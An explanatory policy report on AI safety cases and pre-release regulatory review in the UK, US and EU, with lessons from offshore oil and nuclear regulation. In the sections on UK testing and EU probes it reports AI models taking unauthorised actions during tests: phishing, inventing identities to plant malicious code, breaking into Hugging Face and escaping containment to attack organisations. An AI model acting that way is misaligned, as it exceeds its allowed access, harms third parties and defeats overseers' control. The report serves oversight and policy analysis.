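# Safety cases submitted to regulators before AI models are released: quality, volume and verification

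## What is a safety case, and why would a regulator ask for one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually before a major decision such as opening a plant or releasing a product. Someone else then judges whether the argument holds. British regulators have long used safety cases in nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, and the railways.

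More recently, researchers, governments and some developers have taken up the method for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases are becoming a larger part of leading developers' own safety policies. Few laws yet require an AI developer to submit a full safety case, so most practical experience of accepting and refusing them comes from older industries, and the AI literature is mostly proposals, templates and worked sketches.

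### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases at AISI*, a research plan from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. That definition requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a particular use of the system in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts in *Safety cases for frontier AI*.

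The developer specifies in the scope which system the argument covers and under what conditions: which safeguards are in place, who has access, and how long the argument should hold. The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence is the observable facts that support the lowest claims, such as test results, expert judgements and company records. For AI models, most of the evidence has to come from watching how the model behaves because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, the models are too opaque for anyone to prove their properties by analysis.

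The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Even a long list of completed tests does not meet that standard, because the developer also has to explain why those tests are enough.

Researchers disagree about how precise the objective can be. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative objective ("no unacceptable cyber risk"). They argued that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical objective reliably, and that a number would suggest rigour the field did not have. They acknowledge that their objective leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

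Goemans and colleagues also describe two ways to link a broad claim to something testable. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each way of causing harm. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, so that "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability exercises". The developer also has to defend the assumption behind each method, namely that the list of parts is complete or that the exercises resemble real attacks.

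### A worked example: novices and biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free online account. The top claim in its safety case is that the model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The simplest support for this is an inability argument, meaning that the model could not give such help even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps, and the table below adapts them. The evidence in the table is illustrative, though a real trial like the one in the third row exists.

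| Sub-claim | Piece of evidence |
|---|---|
| Every realistic route from novice to weapon runs through hands-on laboratory work | A threat-modelling report by outside virologists |
| Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production are fair stand-ins for that work | Written judgements from laboratory specialists |
| Novices with the model do not complete these tasks materially more often than novices with the internet alone | A randomised laboratory trial |
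| The trial drew out what the model can really do | Test records showing that the model's safeguards were off and participants had training in its use |
| The result will hold for as long as the release lasts | A forecast of what better prompting and added tools could contribute |

For the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with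 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

A reviewer could object to this evidence for the third sub-claim, although it looks good, because only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, too few to distinguish "no help" from "a lot of help". The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a model that more than doubles a novice's chances. Finding no significant difference does not establish that the model gives no material help. The sub-claim therefore lacks support, and so does the top claim that depends on it, even though every figure in the submission is correct. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers write known defeaters into the safety case themselves.

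The developer has a partial reply. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The dispute is then about what "materially" means. Whether a 1.4-fold improvement is acceptable is a value judgement that laboratory results cannot settle, and the developer needed to fix the answer in the objective before seeing the data. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so a developer releasing a newer model would have to repeat it or show why the old result still applies.

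In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected models to eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds, after which developers could no longer rely on inability arguments and would have to argue from safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument for a hypothetical assistant that would give real help to people trying to misuse it if it had no safeguards. The developer pays a red team to try to get round the safeguards and records how many harmful requests the team fulfils per hour. A mathematical model then combines these results with estimates of how much time a novice would be willing to spend, to calculate the risk the assistant adds compared with a world without it.

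This argument needs more assumptions than the inability argument. It assumes that the red team is more competent than the average novice attacker, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and that the developer can fix a failing safeguard within about a month. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet produce full and correct safety cases for frontier AI.

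### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue

Safety cases owe much of their standing in Britain to one accident. On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, set off a series of fires, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found failures of communication and weak management control at the operator, Occidental. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and that the courts had convicted the company over some of them (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen thought the inspection system had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole.

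Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that each operator should assess its installation comprehensively and submit the result to the regulator as a safety case. New installations could not start operating until the regulator had accepted their safety cases. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to an evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over offshore safety.

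Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the reform as transferring responsibility for safety to the operator. Wakeham's account was narrower and probably more accurate. He said the operator had always had the primary responsibility. The reform also required the operator to argue, in writing and in advance, that it was meeting that responsibility.

Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, contrasted Britain's offshore safety regime with its existing rules for onshore chemical sites, which followed an explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976. Barrell, who headed HSE's offshore division, explained that onshore companies only had to give certain information, while offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate and carried the burden of proving that they had taken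 every reasonably practicable measure. A regulator can simply file information, but it has to decide whether to accept a demonstration, and Barrell treated that decision as fundamental to the regime.

### Why not simply write rules?

The older offshore approach was to apply one set of rigid rules to every platform and send inspectors to enforce them. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, calls this kind of regulation prescriptive, meaning that a company claims to be safe because it has met the regulator's technical requirements. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the goal and leaves the company to show how it has met it. Critics of prescriptive regulation complain that companies end up following procedures without understanding their risks, and that fixed requirements hold back industries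 where technology changes quickly.

A prescriptive rule for the biological example might cap a model's score on a named test of virology knowledge, which an official could check quickly. But Hong and colleagues found that models that perform strongly on such tests gave only a modest benefit in the laboratory, so the cap could have stopped a release for a weak reason. A later model might stay under the cap and still help novices in ways the test does not measure. Nobody could have chosen the right cap in advance, because nobody knew how the score related to the danger.

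Buhl and colleagues say that goal-based review suits an industry where experts are unsure which measures work, rules go out of date faster than governments can amend them, and companies know much more than the regulator. They add that it is easier to justify when there are few companies and they can afford the cost. They judge that frontier AI probably meets all these conditions, but are less sure about its level of risk, on which experts disagree.

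But they also identify drawbacks. Two reviewers may judge the same argument differently, each review takes bespoke work, and outsiders may never see the document, which would leave them unable to tell whether the regulator did its job. They suggest combining specific rules for well-understood risks with safety cases at the frontier, where arguments accepted today can later become rules. Their comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

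If AI is so new that nobody knows which measures make a model safe, a regulator cannot write good rules, but a developer cannot show that its model is safe either. Buhl and colleagues accept this and conclude that a sufficiently advanced system should not be deployed until someone can make an adequate case for it. Requiring a safety case would then delay the release, whereas a rule written without that knowledge would be a bad rule. This works only if the regulator has the power to refuse a release and the competence to notice gaps in the case.

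### Other documents that do part of the same job

AI developers already produce several kinds of safety document, and the names are easy to confuse. Any of these documents counts as a submission once a developer gives it to a public authority.

| Document | Covers | What the developer sets out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | Its standing policy: danger thresholds, tests and planned safeguards |
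| System card | A model at or near release | A public account of tests, limits and safeguards |
| Risk report | One or more of the developer's models | An argument about how large the remaining risk is |
| Model Report | One model | What signatories of the EU Code of Practice must tell the European Commission's AI Office |
| Safety case | One system in one stated use | An argument that the risk is low enough, with the evidence for it |

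The framework is furthest from a safety case because it describes a policy rather than a particular model. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets the "High" biological threshold at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat. Amazon's framework has a comparable threshold, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports how one model compared with it, using automated benchmarks and studies with human participants. To turn such a report into a safety case, a developer would also have to defend the threshold and explain why a model below it is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases from such reports by this extra step.

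They also observe that system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments, whose reasoning the reader must reconstruct. A risk report comes closer to a safety case, but its author is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of frontier models, acknowledges that its testing drew out the models' abilities only weakly and that, with more effort, some might already exceed its biological threshold. That finding is useful in a risk report, but a safety case would fail if it contained it. The Model Report is a different kind of document because its recipient and the Code of Practice define it. How closely it resembles a safety case depends on what the signatory includes.

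### The reviewer's position

A regulator asks for a safety case because the developer knows more about the system than anyone else, but this also makes the case hard to judge. The developer trained the model, chose the tests and saw every result, including those it left out. Buhl and colleagues add that some of this knowledge is tacit and would be difficult to pass on even if the developer were required to share it. The developer also has an incentive to argue that the model is safe, since its revenue and competitive position may depend on the release date.

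The laboratory trial shows how much room this leaves for selective reporting. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and published everything. A developer who had the same data but did neither could report only that novices with AI completed the full sequence slightly less often than novices without it, while a critic could report only that the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both statements are true, but a reviewer who saw only one could not guess the other.

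Cullen concluded that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained. Managers who make that mistake can sincerely write a safety case that is wrong.

Any authority that relies on submissions faces three problems. The first is quality, since a developer may argue badly or use weak evidence, so that even an honest submission fails to support its conclusion. The second is volume, since the argument can be hard to find in a long submission. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that offshore safety cases have reached 800 to 1,000 pages. The third is misreporting, where false statements, omissions, selective testing or honest errors mislead the reviewer, who may not be able to detect them from the document alone.

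## What must AI developers submit before release today?

Unlike Britain's offshore operators, AI developers in Europe and the United States do not have to wait for a regulator to accept a safety case. Some have to give an authority documents by the day of release, and some let government staff test a model beforehand. But if the authority does nothing, the model comes out on the date its developer chose. (China, where public AI services go through a filing system before launch, works differently.)

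The regimes differ mainly in what the authority may do with the material. At a minimum, it can read the document it receives. An authority with more power can require the developer to answer questions, run its own tests on the model, or stop a release and pull a model from the market. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Regime | Document or access | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | What the authority may do |
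|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency report | Transparency report due at release | Everyone | Yes | Read and check; no approval |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal deployment | Not tied to a release | State Office of Emergency Services | No | Read and check; no approval |
| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Group led by the National Security Agency | No | Test, if the developer agrees |
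| United Kingdom | Access to the model | By agreement | AI Security Institute | Some findings | Test, if the developer agrees |
| EU, Code of Practice | Safety framework | About a week before a developer's first covered model reaches the market | AI Office | In full only if the developer publishes it | Question, test, restrict or recall |
| EU, Code of Practice | Model Report | Day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | In full only if the developer publishes it | Question, test, restrict or recall |

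### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mostly on publication. Developers publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They also send the state's regulators summaries of their risk assessments for internal deployment. These summaries matter because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

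The reasoning behind SB 53 is called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains it as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that prove useless, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules later.

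By that account, the law succeeds if it produces good information, even if it never delays a release. But the information comes from the companies. Before a developer submits a summary of an internal risk assessment, it judges the risk from its test data and then decides which parts of that judgement to pass on.

Ziosi and her co-authors acknowledge that California's system for checking developers is unfinished. They write that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state also still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These are large gaps for a regime that depends on verification. The report is sympathetic to the law, and some of its contributors have since taken jobs with interested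 parties: one author now works at Anthropic, another works at the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers works at OpenAI.

California's SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's early choices matter more as this approach spreads, because a developer that has written a framework to Californian standards will want to use it elsewhere.

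### Testing by consent in Washington and London

The US federal government asks developers for voluntary access to the model itself. In June 2026, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to draw up a framework under which developers would let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that an executive order cannot create new obligations or penalties unless it enforces powers that a statute already grants.

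Government testers with access to the model can choose their own tests and see every result, which they can't do with documents alone. But the window is at most 30 days, too short to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial of novices, which needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions. Automated tests of hacking ability fit the schedule much better, and the framework is meant for cybersecurity, according to Semafor.

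Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish it. Two of the companies under review therefore have some idea of the terms, but their competitors' customers, Congress and the public may not. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers and leave out cheaper AI software.

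De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that it should keep some technical details secret. Her complaint is about procedure. She wants the government to state:

- which capabilities bring a model under review;
- how long a review can last and what happens when the time runs out;
- how it picks the organisations that get early access;
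- how a developer can appeal;
- what the public will learn.

Her precedent is export control. For decades, the US government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A developer could look up the threshold and know whether the rules applied.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶. De Mooy thinks such a threshold is useful for deciding which developers to examine but is a poor measure of danger. Developers can plan a training run to stay just under it, better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, and a little further training can change what a model can do. She would combine the threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for material changes after training.

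Three episodes from the summer of 2026 lend some support to her argument. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before wider access. Roughly 100 organisations received approved access under unpublished criteria. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses. She suspects that developers cooperate because they expect resistance to be worse for them, which would make their cooperation less voluntary in practice than it is in law.

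Semafor's columnist thinks the secrecy hides little, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He agrees that it does not inspire confidence, and notes that nobody accepts secret tests for drugs or cars. But he believes the real purpose of the testing is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, especially in offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private in any case.

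The two positions depend on what the 30 days are meant to achieve. If the government is mainly previewing new capabilities for its own use, it has good reason to keep the results secret, but the public then learns little about safety. De Mooy expects that the government could attract developers by letting them announce that a model had completed the review. The announcement would be of very little use to a hospital or a bank as long as the criteria stay secret, because they could not know what the model had passed.

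The accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary too, so it does not supply the missing authority. The US government has used export controls to take a model out of service, but no published rule connects that power to the results of pre-release testing.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute also tests frontier models itself, with their developers' consent. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations between 25 and 28 July 2026, and that the models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by inventing identities, sending phishing emails and persuading a developer to approve the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in tests for which the Institute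 had switched off the model's filters against hacking.

The Institute spotted the activity in traffic leaving its own network, contained it within about an hour and published a report on 4 August. It did not have to rely on a developer's account of how frequent or serious the behaviour was. The episode also showed that testing a capable model is risky, even for a specialist government body. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the Institute cannot block the release of a model it is worried about.

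### What the EU requires in law and by agreement

Of these authorities, only the EU has the legal power to question a developer, test its model and take it off the market. Its AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model (usually the developer) and further duties on providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

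Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires all providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intrusion.

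Not all of these duties lead to a submission. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that have signed the Code submit their technical documentation only at the request of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers should notify the Commission of any model with systemic risk and report serious incidents. Signatories of the Code of Practice should also submit their safety framework and a Model Report for each model, while companies that have not signed should explain how they intend to comply by other means. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations, so the AI Office may still know little about some older models.

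The Model Report comes from the Code, not the Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law. It still shapes most of what the AI Office receives because, according to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it.

### Inside a Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the developer to explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed. The developer must also identify foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

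This part comes close to a safety case, because the developer has to argue that the risk is low enough and name possible defeaters. The main difference is in the objective, because each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its framework. The Model Report therefore shows whether the model meets a standard the developer chose. The developer has to justify that standard, and the AI Office can question it, but a reviewer comparing two Model Reports may find that they define acceptable risk differently.

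The Code is stricter about evidence. Developers must report all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, along with how they ran and scored each test and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. They must also compare the risk with and without safeguards. A company following the Code that had the results of Hong and colleagues' trial could not submit the success rate for the full sequence and leave out the intermediate steps.

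Developers must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents a company from showing only its most reassuring transcripts, but if a model does something alarming in one run out of 20, five samples will miss it about 77% of the time. A hundred samples would miss it less than 1% of the time, and the AI Office can ask for more than five. The developer must also include any transcripts that matter for understanding a risk, although it decides which ones those are.

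Several other parts of the Model Report help a reviewer to judge the tests:

- The developer describes what access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside evaluators, or arranges for the outsiders to tell the AI Office directly.
- It attaches available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. If no outsider evaluated the model, it has to explain why the Code allowed that.
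- It describes the limits of its safeguards as well as the safeguards themselves.
- It outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.
- It flags changes that could affect risk assessment more widely, for example if humans find the model's written reasoning harder to follow than before.

The AI Office sees all this unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. That exception could matter for US companies' models if developers obtain classified test results under Executive Order 14409.

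### How late the documents arrive

The Model Report's deadline is much easier to meet than its content requirements. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code puts its first covered model on the EU market on Monday 30 November 2026. It must confirm its safety framework by 16 November, and then has five business days, until 23 November, to give the AI Office access to the framework. The Model Report is due on 30 November, the day of release.

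The AI Office would then have a week to review the company's general policy before release, but no guaranteed time to review the Model Report. A developer can send the report earlier, but the Code does not require it.

The developer may also get an extension of up to 15 business days, in this example until 21 December, if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. In return, the developer must send an interim report without delay, containing the justification for release and the information on wider changes in risk. The interim report need not include the evaluation results, the samples or the outside reports. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument without the supporting evidence for three weeks while the public is already using the model.

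The European Commission's Code calls for developers to keep the Model Report current after release. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. For its most capable models, the developer must provide an update at least every six months. Exceptions include when the model has not changed or a more capable successor is less than a month away.

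### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

From August 2025 the AI Office could receive documents and discuss them with developers, but it could not compel anyone to answer. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, when Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act became enforceable.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before a request is sent, and a scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send one.

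Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough, as Mondaq explains. The most intrusive measures are in Article 93, which allows the Commission to tell a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. In principle, the AI Office could then begin asking questions well before release, but nothing requires it to do so, and the release does not have to wait for the answers. The Commission has described technical dialogues with companies as its "first tool of choice" and said it may use its enforcement powers if those talks are not sufficient.

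The AI Office will need specialist staff for either approach. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also call on the 60-member scientific panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. Outside experts can help interpret difficult results, but the office still needs employees with time to read every Model Report. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

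### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Wright and Mätzler, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know.

The Commission's account rules out the later date. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had first used the powers "this week". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that more than 30 companies had received requests. Both reports are consistent with Monday 24 August.

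One group of requests concerned safety and security. The AI Office asked how companies protect their models and buildings, how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked what access they give to outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. The other group of requests concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summaries or taken part in informal talks.

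Sources disagree on how many companies received the questions. Mondaq and Nemko Digital report that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. But Virkkunen later put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the total Borak reported, so "more than 30" probably covers both groups. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

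The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, providers of certain AI systems can decline to answer a simple request, although they risk a fine if they answer misleadingly. The text of Article 91 is firmer for general-purpose models: the provider "shall supply the information requested".

Much of what the AI Office asked for should already be in a Model Report, which must cover security measures, the access given to outside evaluators and the evaluators' own reports. The AI Office may have asked again for several reasons. Some recipients may not have signed the Code, or may offer only older models that have until 2027 to comply. Others may have submitted Model Reports that were too vague. The AI Office may also have wanted answers on which it could impose a fine. The published accounts fit each of these reasons, so the requests don't prove that the Model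 Reports were poor.

Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. She said that assessing advanced models was becoming harder and required expertise and enough time. That need for time is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets developers submit the main document on the day of release.

### Incidents during testing, and whether the law reaches them

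The Commission next questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during testing. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked its questions in October. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, Virkkunen said that specific questions had gone out the previous Friday. Either there were two rounds of questions or one of the dates is wrong.

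She told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture of how many there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Any regime that relies on submissions can miss incidents that companies fail to detect. Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. An honest company that monitors its models badly may therefore report late or not at all, and regulators in Brussels cannot tell from its silence whether it had anything to report.

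The incidents have also exposed a disagreement about how far the AI Act extends. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think it covers models on the market but not models still being tested, while others dispute this. A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. He said the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase as such, but the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

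On this reading, a developer has duties under the Act during testing only if containment fails. A company that tested recklessly would have none if its containment happened to hold. The opposing reading is even less attractive for anyone who wants review before release, because a model could do damage in several countries and remain outside the Act until its developer put it on sale.

Both companies have signed the Code, which goes further than either reading. Signatories commit to assess risks during development and to track and report serious incidents throughout the model's life, including before release. It is unsettled whether the Commission could hold a company to these commitments if a court decided that the Act itself did not apply.

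Formal proceedings may provide an answer. In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

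## How does a regulator review a submission, step by step?

Regulators in other industries have spent decades working out how to review a submission before a product reaches the public. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the argument that a new reactor design is safe, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the data behind a new medicine. China reviews AI services before launch, mainly by comparing test results with a pass mark. Of the three, only the Chinese system covers AI, and its tests mostly concern what a chatbot may say, so most of the lessons for frontier models come by analogy.

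### Reactor designs in Britain: reviewing an argument

A company that hopes to build a new type of reactor in Britain can ask for a Generic Design Assessment before anyone has picked a site. According to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the assessment is voluntary and its outcome is not legally binding. Companies usually want it anyway, because they can change a design far more easily on paper than after construction begins.

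A government minister first asks ONR to assess the design, and ONR does not start until the company has agreed to pay ONR's costs. The review has three steps.

| Step | Planned length | What ONR concentrates on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | The scope, gaps in the documents, and how the company produces its safety case |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | The main safety claims and methods, to find any flaw that would rule out the design |
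| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | A sample of the evidence behind the claims |

ONR looks at how the company writes and checks its safety case before studying most of the evidence. A company that claims a component almost never fails has to show that the process behind the claim was rigorous enough to support it, with qualified authors and an independent review.

The company must also fix the design that ONR reviews. It lists every document that defines the design and freezes the list on an agreed date, and the safety case must match that frozen design exactly. If the company later wants to make changes, it grades each one by its effect on safety and alerts ONR to the more significant ones. Without this rule, ONR could accept the safety case for one reactor design while the company developed a different one.

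ONR holds a readiness review before each new step. The company does its own review first, including an internal challenge, and gives ONR the results. ONR moves on only when it is satisfied with the work on every technical topic and believes the company can supply the documents for the next step. A full assessment normally covers 22 topics, from chemistry to human factors.

No team could read a whole safety case in equal depth, so inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) review the top-level claims broadly and then sample the areas where a weakness would be most serious. They may also sample less significant areas, or ones where the risks look poorly controlled. In each sample they try to follow a claim through the argument to the evidence. ONR tells the company what it plans to sample, which helps with scheduling but also lets the company concentrate its best work there.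 ONR can also move from review to verification by commissioning its own calculations and research at the company's expense.

ONR grades its questions by seriousness:

- A regulatory query asks for clarification and need not imply a fault.
- A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve.
- A regulatory issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design.

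For observations and issues, the company has to submit a plan with a timetable. ONR publishes both, along with its assessment reports, after removing commercial and security details. The company publishes parts of its safety case for public comment and has to respond to relevant points.

At the end of the assessment, ONR can accept the design for ten years, accept it provisionally with a list of significant problems still to solve, or decline to accept it. Even after acceptance, the future operator needs a site licence, and then ONR's specific permission before any construction that affects nuclear safety. These later decisions give companies much of their reason to take the voluntary assessment seriously, because a company that ignored a serious objection could expect to face it again. Voluntary AI testing in Washington and London is not followed by a similar permission stage.

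### One reactor design, from start to finish

ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000, a reactor that China General Nuclear and its partners wanted to build at Bradwell in Essex, began in January 2017 under an older, four-step version of the process. The last step alone took 23 months and occupied more than 40 specialist inspectors, according to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022).

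In that step, the company sent more than 3,400 documents, or nearly 150 a month. Over the whole assessment, ONR attended more than 900 technical meetings, raised 1,681 queries and made 56 observations. It spent about £9.3 million on outside specialists, on top of the cost of its own staff.

ONR concluded in January 2022 that it should accept the design. By then the work had led to 95 design modifications. These are better evidence of a useful review than the number of meetings, because they changed the reactor as well as the paperwork. But the total doesn't show how much each modification reduced the risk, or how many the company would have made anyway.

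ONR's acceptance also came with 243 findings for the future operator to resolve, which ONR made public. It records a finding when the general case is good enough but needs more evidence later, for example because that evidence depends on the site or on equipment that no one has made yet.

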